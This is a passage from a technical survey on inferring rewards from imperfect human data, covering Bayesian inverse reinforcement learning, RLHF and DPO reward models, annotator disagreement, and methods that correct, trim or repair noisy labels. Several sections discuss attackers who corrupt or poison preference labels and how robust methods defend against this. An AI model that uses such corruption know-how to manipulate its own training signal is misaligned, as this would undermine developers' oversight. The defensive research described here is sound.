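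A low bound can therefore mean that a policy is bad or merely that it is unfamiliar. More information distinguishes these cases, and two rankings were enough here.

### Asking for demonstrations where they help most

When the posterior leaves an important choice open, the program can request a demonstration that would help settle it. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* presents PAC-EIG, a method for choosing where that demonstration should start. The method compares the current policy's action in each state with every alternative and classifies the possible loss as none, small, or too large. It then picks the starting state whose demonstration should reveal the most about these classifications.

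Uncertainty about what the demonstrator will do is a poor guide to where to request demonstrations. An earlier method requested them in states where the demonstrator's actions were hardest to predict. One test grid had a "jail" that no action could leave. Every action in the jail was equally good, so the demonstrator chose at random, and the earlier method kept requesting demonstrations there without learning anything useful. PAC-EIG learned an optimal policy within ten demonstrations in all 16 runs.

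PAC-EIG was the first such method with a guarantee for noisy demonstrators. Let κ be the loss that the user will tolerate and δ the acceptable probability of exceeding it. With |S| states and |A| actions, the expected number of queries before the program finds an acceptable policy is at most

4h|A|²(|A| − 1)³|S| / [δ(1 − exp(−β(1 − γ)κ))²]

where h, the initial uncertainty about the classes, is at most ln 3 · |S||A|(|A| − 1). For ten junctions with two roads each, β = 1, γ = 0.9, κ = 1 and δ = 0.1, this comes to about 3.9 million queries. In practice, a version that gives more weight to frequently visited states reached zero loss within 50 queries on a grid of 100 states. The theorem shows that the method can't get stuck, but its number is useless for planning a budget.

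"Noisy" here means Boltzmann-distributed with a known β. If some answers come from a lost driver, the program can reach its target probability and stop with the wrong policy. But targeted queries let the user choose who answers, so it is easier to rely on trusted people than with old recordings.

A program can also choose the environment for demonstrations. Villin and colleagues' method first collects demonstrations in every available environment, then repeatedly picks the environment that would add the most information. It needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn an equally transferable reward.

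### How far Bayesian IRL now scales

For a long time, Bayesian IRL worked only on small problems. In August 2026, *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* introduced QVIRL, which can learn from raw images. A neural network estimates the mean and spread of every action value, and how strongly the values vary together. QVIRL then derives the reward from the action values, as ValueWalk does.

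On 100 random grids, QVIRL's 90% intervals contained the true reward in 90% of states, compared with 52% for AVRIL, an earlier fast method. Trained on 20 demonstrations of each Atari game, QVIRL scored 19.7 in Pong and 701 in Space Invaders, close to IQ-Learn's 20.0 and 740. Unlike IQ-Learn, it also returned a posterior. Training on a single graphics processor took about 90 minutes for Pong and seven hours for Space Invaders.

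The approximation seems weaker in the tails of the posterior, where caution matters most. On the grids, where the optimal return is 100, switching QVIRL from maximising the average to maximising CVaR lowered its true return from 70.8 to 66.9. It raised the average over the worst 10% of the posterior only from 49.0 to 49.7. ValueWalk, which is slower but more exact, did better on both measures.

The demonstrators in these tests were Boltzmann-rational, and QVIRL was given their β. Its accurate intervals therefore show that it approximates the posterior well when the behavioural model is right, but not that the intervals would contain the true reward if some demonstrations were anomalous.

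### Caution under a wrong posterior

BROIL and the performance bounds account only for rewards to which the posterior still gives appreciable probability, and contamination can concentrate the posterior on the wrong ones. Suppose B is the true reward in the three-reward example, but anomalies have shifted some of its probability to A. At λ = 0.5, BROIL mixes the routes only if B's probability is at least about 6%. Below that, it always takes the bridge, and its return on every trip is 15 lower than the tunnel's. Once B's probability falls below 5%, a 95% lower bound on the bridge's return is −12, while the true return is −30.

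The most cautious option is to ignore the probabilities. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) propose choosing the policy with the smallest worst-case loss over all rewards that fit the feedback. If A, B and C all fit, the planner takes the bridge on half of the trips and loses at most 7.5 on average compared with the best policy. When the worst-case loss is too large, Lazzati and Metelli recommend collecting more feedback if possible.

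The guarantee holds only if the true reward is among those that fit the demonstrations. If a bad demonstration has excluded B, the planner always takes the bridge and calculates a worst-case loss of zero, but the real loss is 15.

Protection against bad demonstrations therefore has to start when the reward is inferred. BROIL doesn't provide it, but it can use any posterior, including one from a method that gives bad demonstrations less weight, such as Zheng and colleagues'. That would help if a few drivers were lost, but not if most drivers were wrong about the bridge.

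## Imperfect human data in robots and language models

Developers of language models face the same problem as the taxi planner, but with far more data from many more people. In their arithmetic test, Kim and colleagues inferred a language model's reward from demonstrations, but developers more often ask people which of two responses they prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a program fits a reward function, called a reward model, to these answers and then trains the language model to earn that reward.

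### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, describe the standard procedure. An annotator reads a prompt x and two responses, and marks one of them, y⁺, as better than the other, y⁻. The Bradley–Terry model, which T-REX also applies to ranked demonstrations, gives this answer the probability

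P(y⁺ preferred | x) = exp(r(x, y⁺)) / [exp(r(x, y⁺)) + exp(r(x, y⁻))]

This is the Boltzmann model with two options and β = 1, where the reward of a whole response replaces the action value. The program adjusts r, usually a neural network, to make the recorded answers as probable as possible.

It then trains the language model to earn a high reward without moving far from a reference model. If η is the strength of the penalty for moving away, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to its reference probability times exp(r/η). Direct preference optimization (DPO) inverts this relationship to write the reward in terms of the policy. It then fits the policy directly to the comparisons, so it needs no separate reward model.

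Comparisons are easier to interpret than trips in some ways. The program doesn't have to solve a planning problem, and the annotator's options are known exactly, which avoids the choice-set errors that Freedman and colleagues studied. But a comparison is a single answer, whereas a trip contains many decisions by one driver. If nobody records who gave the answer, the program has almost no data for estimating that person's reliability.

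There may also be no correct answer. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) traces many disagreements among annotators to response length and format, personal taste, and whether and how the model should refuse a request. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) points out that when annotators differ like this, there is no true label to check an answer against. A contamination rate then makes sense only after someone decides whose preferences the reward model should represent.

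When a correct answer exists, wrong labels shrink reward gaps much as bad driving decisions do. If 10% of labels are reversed at random, a true gap of 2 looks like 1.42 and a true gap of 10 looks like 2.2. Random reversals below 50% don't change which of two responses ranks higher, but they can make a dangerous response look only slightly worse than a dull one.

### How often people disagree, with others and with themselves

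In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate responses to prompts about gender. About three people rated each response, using five-point scales for toxicity, helpfulness and three other qualities. They disagreed in 85.3% of cases, counting a one-point difference as disagreement. The rate would probably be lower for everyday requests, because the responses came from a model without safety filtering.

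Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, is more informative. It was between 0.33 and 0.44 for toxicity within each of the six demographic groups that Ali and colleagues examined. Average ratings also differed between groups. For instance, men rated responses as 18% less toxic than women did. But because agreement within groups was low, training a separate reward model for each group would still leave a lot of disagreement in each model's training data.

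People also give inconsistent ratings. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examines cases where one annotator rated two very similar items on a 100-point scale. In the PRISM dataset, the two ratings were at least 15 points apart in 19.9% of these cases. One person rated the same polite reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, the corresponding figure was 35.7%, but this includes pairs of requests that really did differ in harmfulness. For pairs with the same meaning, 29% of the ratings were more than 15 points apart and 17% more than 30. One annotator gave one version of a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor the highest possible rating and another version the lowest.

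These errors don't cancel out. In PluriHarms, annotators who contradicted themselves less than the median rated requests as 13 points more harmful on average than the others did. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority's verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of the requests. The new verdicts may not be better, because someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent, which could explain part of the pattern. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether this filtering improves a reward model.

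### Estimated error rates depend on the method

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used the program Cleanlab to look for wrong labels in five public datasets. Cleanlab flags a label when a trained classifier confidently predicts a different one.

| Dataset | Source of the labels | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and a language model | 1.4% |
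| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | A language model | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 47.8% |

Nobody checked the flagged labels by hand, so these are not measured error rates. When two responses are nearly equal in quality, honest annotators will often contradict any classifier. The Boltzmann model predicts that even careful annotators choose the less rewarding response 40% of the time when the reward gap is 0.4.

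Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024) had earlier estimated, in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, that 1.2% of the labels for the same HH-RLHF dialogues were outliers. Their method counts a label as an outlier only if the fitted model assigns it a low enough probability. The two estimates differ by a factor of more than 30 because they separate mistakes from close calls differently. A developer whose robust method requires a contamination rate therefore can't simply take the rate from such an audit.

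### Giving each comparison its own correction

Bukharin and colleagues add a correction δ to the reward gap of each comparison:

P(y⁺ preferred | x) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) + δ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

A positive δ explains a surprising label without changing the reward. To stop the program from explaining every label this way, each correction costs λ|δ|, where λ is between 0 and 1. The program alternates between two steps:

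1. Given the current reward gap g between the preferred response and the other one, set δ to ln(1/λ − 1) − g, or to zero if that is negative.
2. Given the corrections, improve the reward model.

At λ = 0.6, a comparison gets a correction if the reward model gives the recorded answer a probability below 40%. In ordinary fitting, a label pulls on the reward gap with a force equal to the probability that the model gives to the opposite answer, which can approach 1. The correction caps this force at λ rather than removing it.

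Bukharin and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots, with a separate reward model and computer-generated preferences. In their harshest test, they reversed the comparisons where one movement was most clearly better than the other. The table gives the resulting policy's return as a percentage of the return of a policy trained on the true reward.

| Labels reversed | HalfCheetah, ordinary fitting | HalfCheetah, with corrections | Ant, ordinary fitting | Ant, with corrections |
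|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.25% | 94% | 90% | 88% | 92% |
| 12.5% | 84% | 87% | 75% | 82% |
| 25% | 9% | 21% | 21% | 26% |

When 25% of the labels were wrong, neither method learned a useful reward. That is well below half, but the wrong labels included all the clearest comparisons.

For language models, Bukharin and colleagues combined the corrections with DPO. Claude 3 Sonnet compared each trained model's responses with those of the model before preference training. The win rate rose from 59.9% with ordinary DPO to 64.1% on dialogue, and from 57.7% to 62.1% on summaries. With 800 test prompts, each rate has a margin of error of about 3 points, so the gains are suggestive. Another method trained a model once, used it to identify and delete doubtful comparisons, and then trained again. It did just as well on summaries (62.6%) but required twice the computation.

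They also prove that the error in the learned reward shrinks towards zero as data accumulate if the number of wrong labels grows more slowly than the dataset. If the contamination rate is constant, their bound on the error stops shrinking. The theorem guarantees learning as fast as from clean data only under the stricter condition that there are no more wrong labels than rewards to estimate, with one reward for each combination of prompt and response. It also provides little information about the effect of the corrections, because the optimal value of every δ is zero at the penalty it uses. The bound therefore holds equally for ordinary fitting with the same limits on the reward.

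### Correcting for a known error rate

If annotators reverse every label with the same known probability ε, the program can subtract the expected effect. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the corrected loss for DPO:

L = [(1 − ε) · L(y⁺, y⁻) − ε · L(y⁻, y⁺)] / (1 − 2ε)

Here L(y⁺, y⁻) is the ordinary loss for the recorded label and L(y⁻, y⁺) is the loss for the reversed one. At ε = 0.5 the denominator is zero, because the labels carry no information.

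The correction is sensitive to ε, the assumed rate of reversed labels. Suppose the true gap is 2 and annotators reverse 10% of labels, so 80.5% of the recorded labels favour the better response. Assuming the correct rate recovers the gap of 2, while assuming 5% gives 1.65 and assuming 15% gives 2.67. At 20%, no finite gap fits, because at most 80% of labels could then favour the better response. All of these rates fall within the 5% to 20% range that, according to the guide, covers most real annotation noise.

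Trimming doesn't require the errors to be random. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) chooses the reward and the fraction 1 − ε of the comparisons that together give the highest likelihood, and ignores the other comparisons. The table compares the methods on many labels for one pair of responses with a true gap of 2.

| Method | Inferred gap, 10% of labels reversed | Inferred gap, clean labels |
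|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fitting | 1.42 | 2.00 |
| Individual corrections, λ = 0.6 | 1.77 | 2.43 |
| Corrected loss, assuming ε = 10% | 2.00 | 3.71 |
| Trimming 10% of labels | 2.13 | 3.83 |

A single repeated comparison is a hard case for individual corrections and trimming, which work better when other comparisons show that a label is odd. But the last column illustrates a general risk. If the assumed error rate is too high, the program treats ordinary disagreement as error and infers too strong a preference.

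Trimming has a guarantee for the reward itself, which most robust methods for demonstrations lack. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) uses trimming when an attacker who has seen the whole dataset can change a fraction ε of it in any way. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features and the comparisons vary enough in every feature, the error in the weights is nearly proportional to ε. If the comparisons vary less, the bound on the resulting policies' shortfall grows with √ε. Language model rewards are not weighted sums of features known in advance, so the guarantee doesn't cover them directly.

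Labels can also arrive one at a time while the program is learning. Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, give less weight to comparisons that involve features the program has little data on, where one false label can do the most harm. They set the weight before seeing the label, so an attacker can't influence it by choosing the label. The user has to supply an upper limit on the number of reversed labels, and the bound on lost reward grows in proportion to that limit. The bound is also larger for cautious planners. If a planner optimises only for the worst 10% of outcomes, the part due to corruption is ten times as large as for a planner that maximises the average.

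Robustness to new situations can conflict with robustness to errors. Mandal and colleagues want a reward model that still works when users ask different kinds of questions from those in the training data, so they give more weight to the comparisons that the model fits worst. These include correct but unfamiliar comparisons, but also mistakes that trimming would have removed.

### Deleting suspicious labels

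Pan and colleagues remove doubtful labels during training, by comparing each one with labels on similar text. Their program works with ratings of single responses rather than comparisons:

1. Represent each prompt and response as a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings are close together.
2. Calculate the cost of matching each recorded rating with each of the reward model's predictions. The cost is the distance between the two texts plus the difference between the rating and the prediction.
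3. Find the cheapest way to match a chosen share of the data, such as 80%, and leave the rest unmatched.
4. Update the reward model on the matched data only, and repeat.

They tested the method by reversing labels in the three datasets where Cleanlab had flagged the fewest labels. On HelpSteer, ordinary training had a mean squared error of 0.083 and their method 0.063. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the errors were 0.089 and 0.057. The best of 15 other methods for noisy labels reached 0.066 on the first dataset and 0.062 on the second. Most of the gain came from leaving data unmatched. A version that did this without comparing the texts reached 0.065 on HelpSteer.

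The method assumes that correct labels agree with the labels on similar text more than wrong labels do. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption may fail if an attacker makes false labels consistent. An error that most annotators share would also go undetected, as the false belief about the bridge did.

Deleting data before training is simpler, but the results are uneven. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 cleaning methods on four datasets by training a language model with DPO on each cleaned version and scoring its responses with an independent reward model. Cleaning raised the average score in only 22 of the 52 combinations of method and dataset.

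The method with the highest average score on all four datasets deleted a comparison if more than half of six public reward models ranked its two responses opposite to its label. On PKU-SafeRLHF it raised the score from 6.32 to 8.48, while reversing the same labels instead of deleting them lowered it to 3.18. Deletion did better in 16 of the 20 cases where Yeh and Li tried both. Reversing a correct label by mistake does more damage than deleting it, because it adds a false label to the data.

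A reward model may give higher scores to responses that other reward models also score highly, so the final score could overstate how well this method works. GPT-4o also compared the method's responses with those obtained from uncleaned data, and rated them at least as good in 65% to 77% of cases. But GPT-4o may have the same bias, and these figures include ties.

### Minority preferences

Suppose that 70% of users want detailed answers and 30% want short ones, and everyone labels the kind they want as better. The fitted reward gap is ln(70/30) = 0.85 in favour of detail. If the reference model gives both kinds of answer equally often and the penalty strength η is 1, the trained model gives short answers 30% of the time, the same as the share of users who want them.

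If three people label each comparison and the developer keeps the majority's choice, short answers win only 21.6% of the labels. If a filter deletes every label to which the reward model assigns a lower probability than the opposite label, no labels favoring short answers remain. Both steps make the data look cleaner and the majority's preference stronger, though nobody made a mistake. A robust method can discount drivers who know a rare shortcut in the same way. Those drivers are better informed than the majority, however, while people who choose short answers simply have a different preference.

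Keeping every label doesn't fully protect the minority. At η = 0.1 the trained model gives short answers only about 2 times in 10,000, because strongly optimising a single reward makes the model follow even a modest majority almost every time. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) warns that even methods designed to respect diversity can reduce several acceptable answers to one target.

Ali and colleagues found that keeping all ratings reduced toxicity about 53% more than training on the majority's rating. This shows that aggregation can discard useful information. However, majority voting also left at most 1,761 labels per quality instead of 5,475, which may explain part of the difference. They used DPO, so the result doesn't show how a separate reward model would have changed.

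A reward model can instead include disagreement in its output. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses the share of annotators who prefer each response, and predicts both an average reward and its spread. A developer can then see that a response is controversial, but the spread alone doesn't show whether annotators hold different values or some clicked at random.

Asking the same person again helps to separate these cases, because someone with a stable minority preference should give the same answer twice, while someone with no opinion often won't. A filter based on self-consistency is therefore less likely to remove minority preferences than one based on agreement with others. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that it still can't detect people who understand the question differently. For example, it would miss an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "comforting",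 because their answers would be consistent.

### Discarding, weighting or repairing robot demonstrations

Robots often learn by copying recorded actions without inferring a reward. Discarding bad demonstrations can help them, but in the recycling-bin experiment, filtering them by apparent quality removed the strategy that worked.

Repair keeps more of the data. Chen, Yong and Sun (2025), in *Restoring Noisy Demonstration for Imitation Learning with Diffusion Models*, use diffusion models, which learn to turn noise back into realistic data step by step. Their method has four stages:

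1. Score every recorded state and every action by how isolated it is from similar ones, and treat the least isolated half of each as clean.
2. Train one diffusion model to reconstruct an action from its state, and another to reconstruct a state from its action, using only pairs in which both seem clean.
3. Where one half of a pair looks corrupted, estimate how much noise it contains and repair it from the other half. If the estimate is low, leave it alone.
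4. Discard pairs in which both halves look corrupted, and train a policy on the rest.

They took demonstrations by skilled programs and added random noise to 20% of states and actions, or 40% in the block-turning task. The table shows how often the resulting policies succeeded.

| Treatment | Picking up an object | Pushing an object | Turning a block in the hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain copying | 44% | 68% | 46% |
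| Plain copying, five policies combined | 51% | 72% | 51% |
| Weighting, five policies combined | 53% | 71% | 55% |
| Repair | 91% | 80% | 52% |
| Repair, five policies combined | 92% | 82% | 55% |

Repairing suspicious data made by far the biggest difference in picking up objects. In the hardest task, it did no better than a method that gives such data less weight. The experiment didn't include a method that simply discards the suspicious data, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the repair.

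Success on the picking task depended heavily on how much of the data the program treated as clean. The success rate was 91% when the program treated 50% of the data as clean, but 33% at 40% and 54% at 90%. Rare actions can look like anomalies even when they are essential. Closing the gripper, for example, takes up only a small part of each recording, but the robot can't pick anything up without it. Chen and colleagues reduce the risk of mistaking such actions for anomalies by comparing each action with its nearest neighbours rather than with the whole dataset.

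The method repairs corrupted recordings but not poor decisions, and Chen and colleagues leave clumsy but accurately recorded demonstrations to future work. They didn't test driving tasks, but the same distinction applies to them. If a GPS reading jumps across the river, the method might be able to correct it from the driver's actions. If a driver takes the tunnel because of a false belief about the bridge, the method has no corrupted reading to repair.

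Repairing actions could also mislead a program that infers a reward. The restored action is the diffusion model's estimate of what a typical demonstrator would have done, not evidence of what this demonstrator wanted. Repairing ordinary mistakes as well would distort the inferred reward gaps, just as deleting those mistakes would.

Asking people to compare robot movements instead of demonstrating them doesn't avoid bad data. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports that human preferences contradicted the simulator's reward in 60% of comparisons on one dataset of a robot hand turning a pen, and in 55% on another. Random errors alone can't push the rate above 50% in a large dataset, so the annotators were probably judging something other than what the simulator rewards. A method that assumes labels are flipped at random would model such data incorrectly.

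### A single reward or a posterior

Bayesian reward inference has so far been mainly a research topic. The standard procedure for language models fits a single reward function by maximum likelihood. Mandal and colleagues mention Bayesian ensembles of reward models only as related work, and none of these studies of noisy preferences reports a deployed system that keeps a posterior over rewards. Companies publish few details about their reward models, so some may use such systems privately.

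A posterior would be most useful on subjects with few comparisons, where it could show that the reward is uncertain. Bayesian REX showed that computing one need not require a lot of computation. But a posterior wouldn't protect a reward model from mislabelled data on well-covered subjects. In the example with a gap of 2 and 10% of labels reversed, a program that ignores the errors typically excludes the true gap from its 95% interval after about 70 labels, and HH-RLHF alone has more than 160,000 comparisons.
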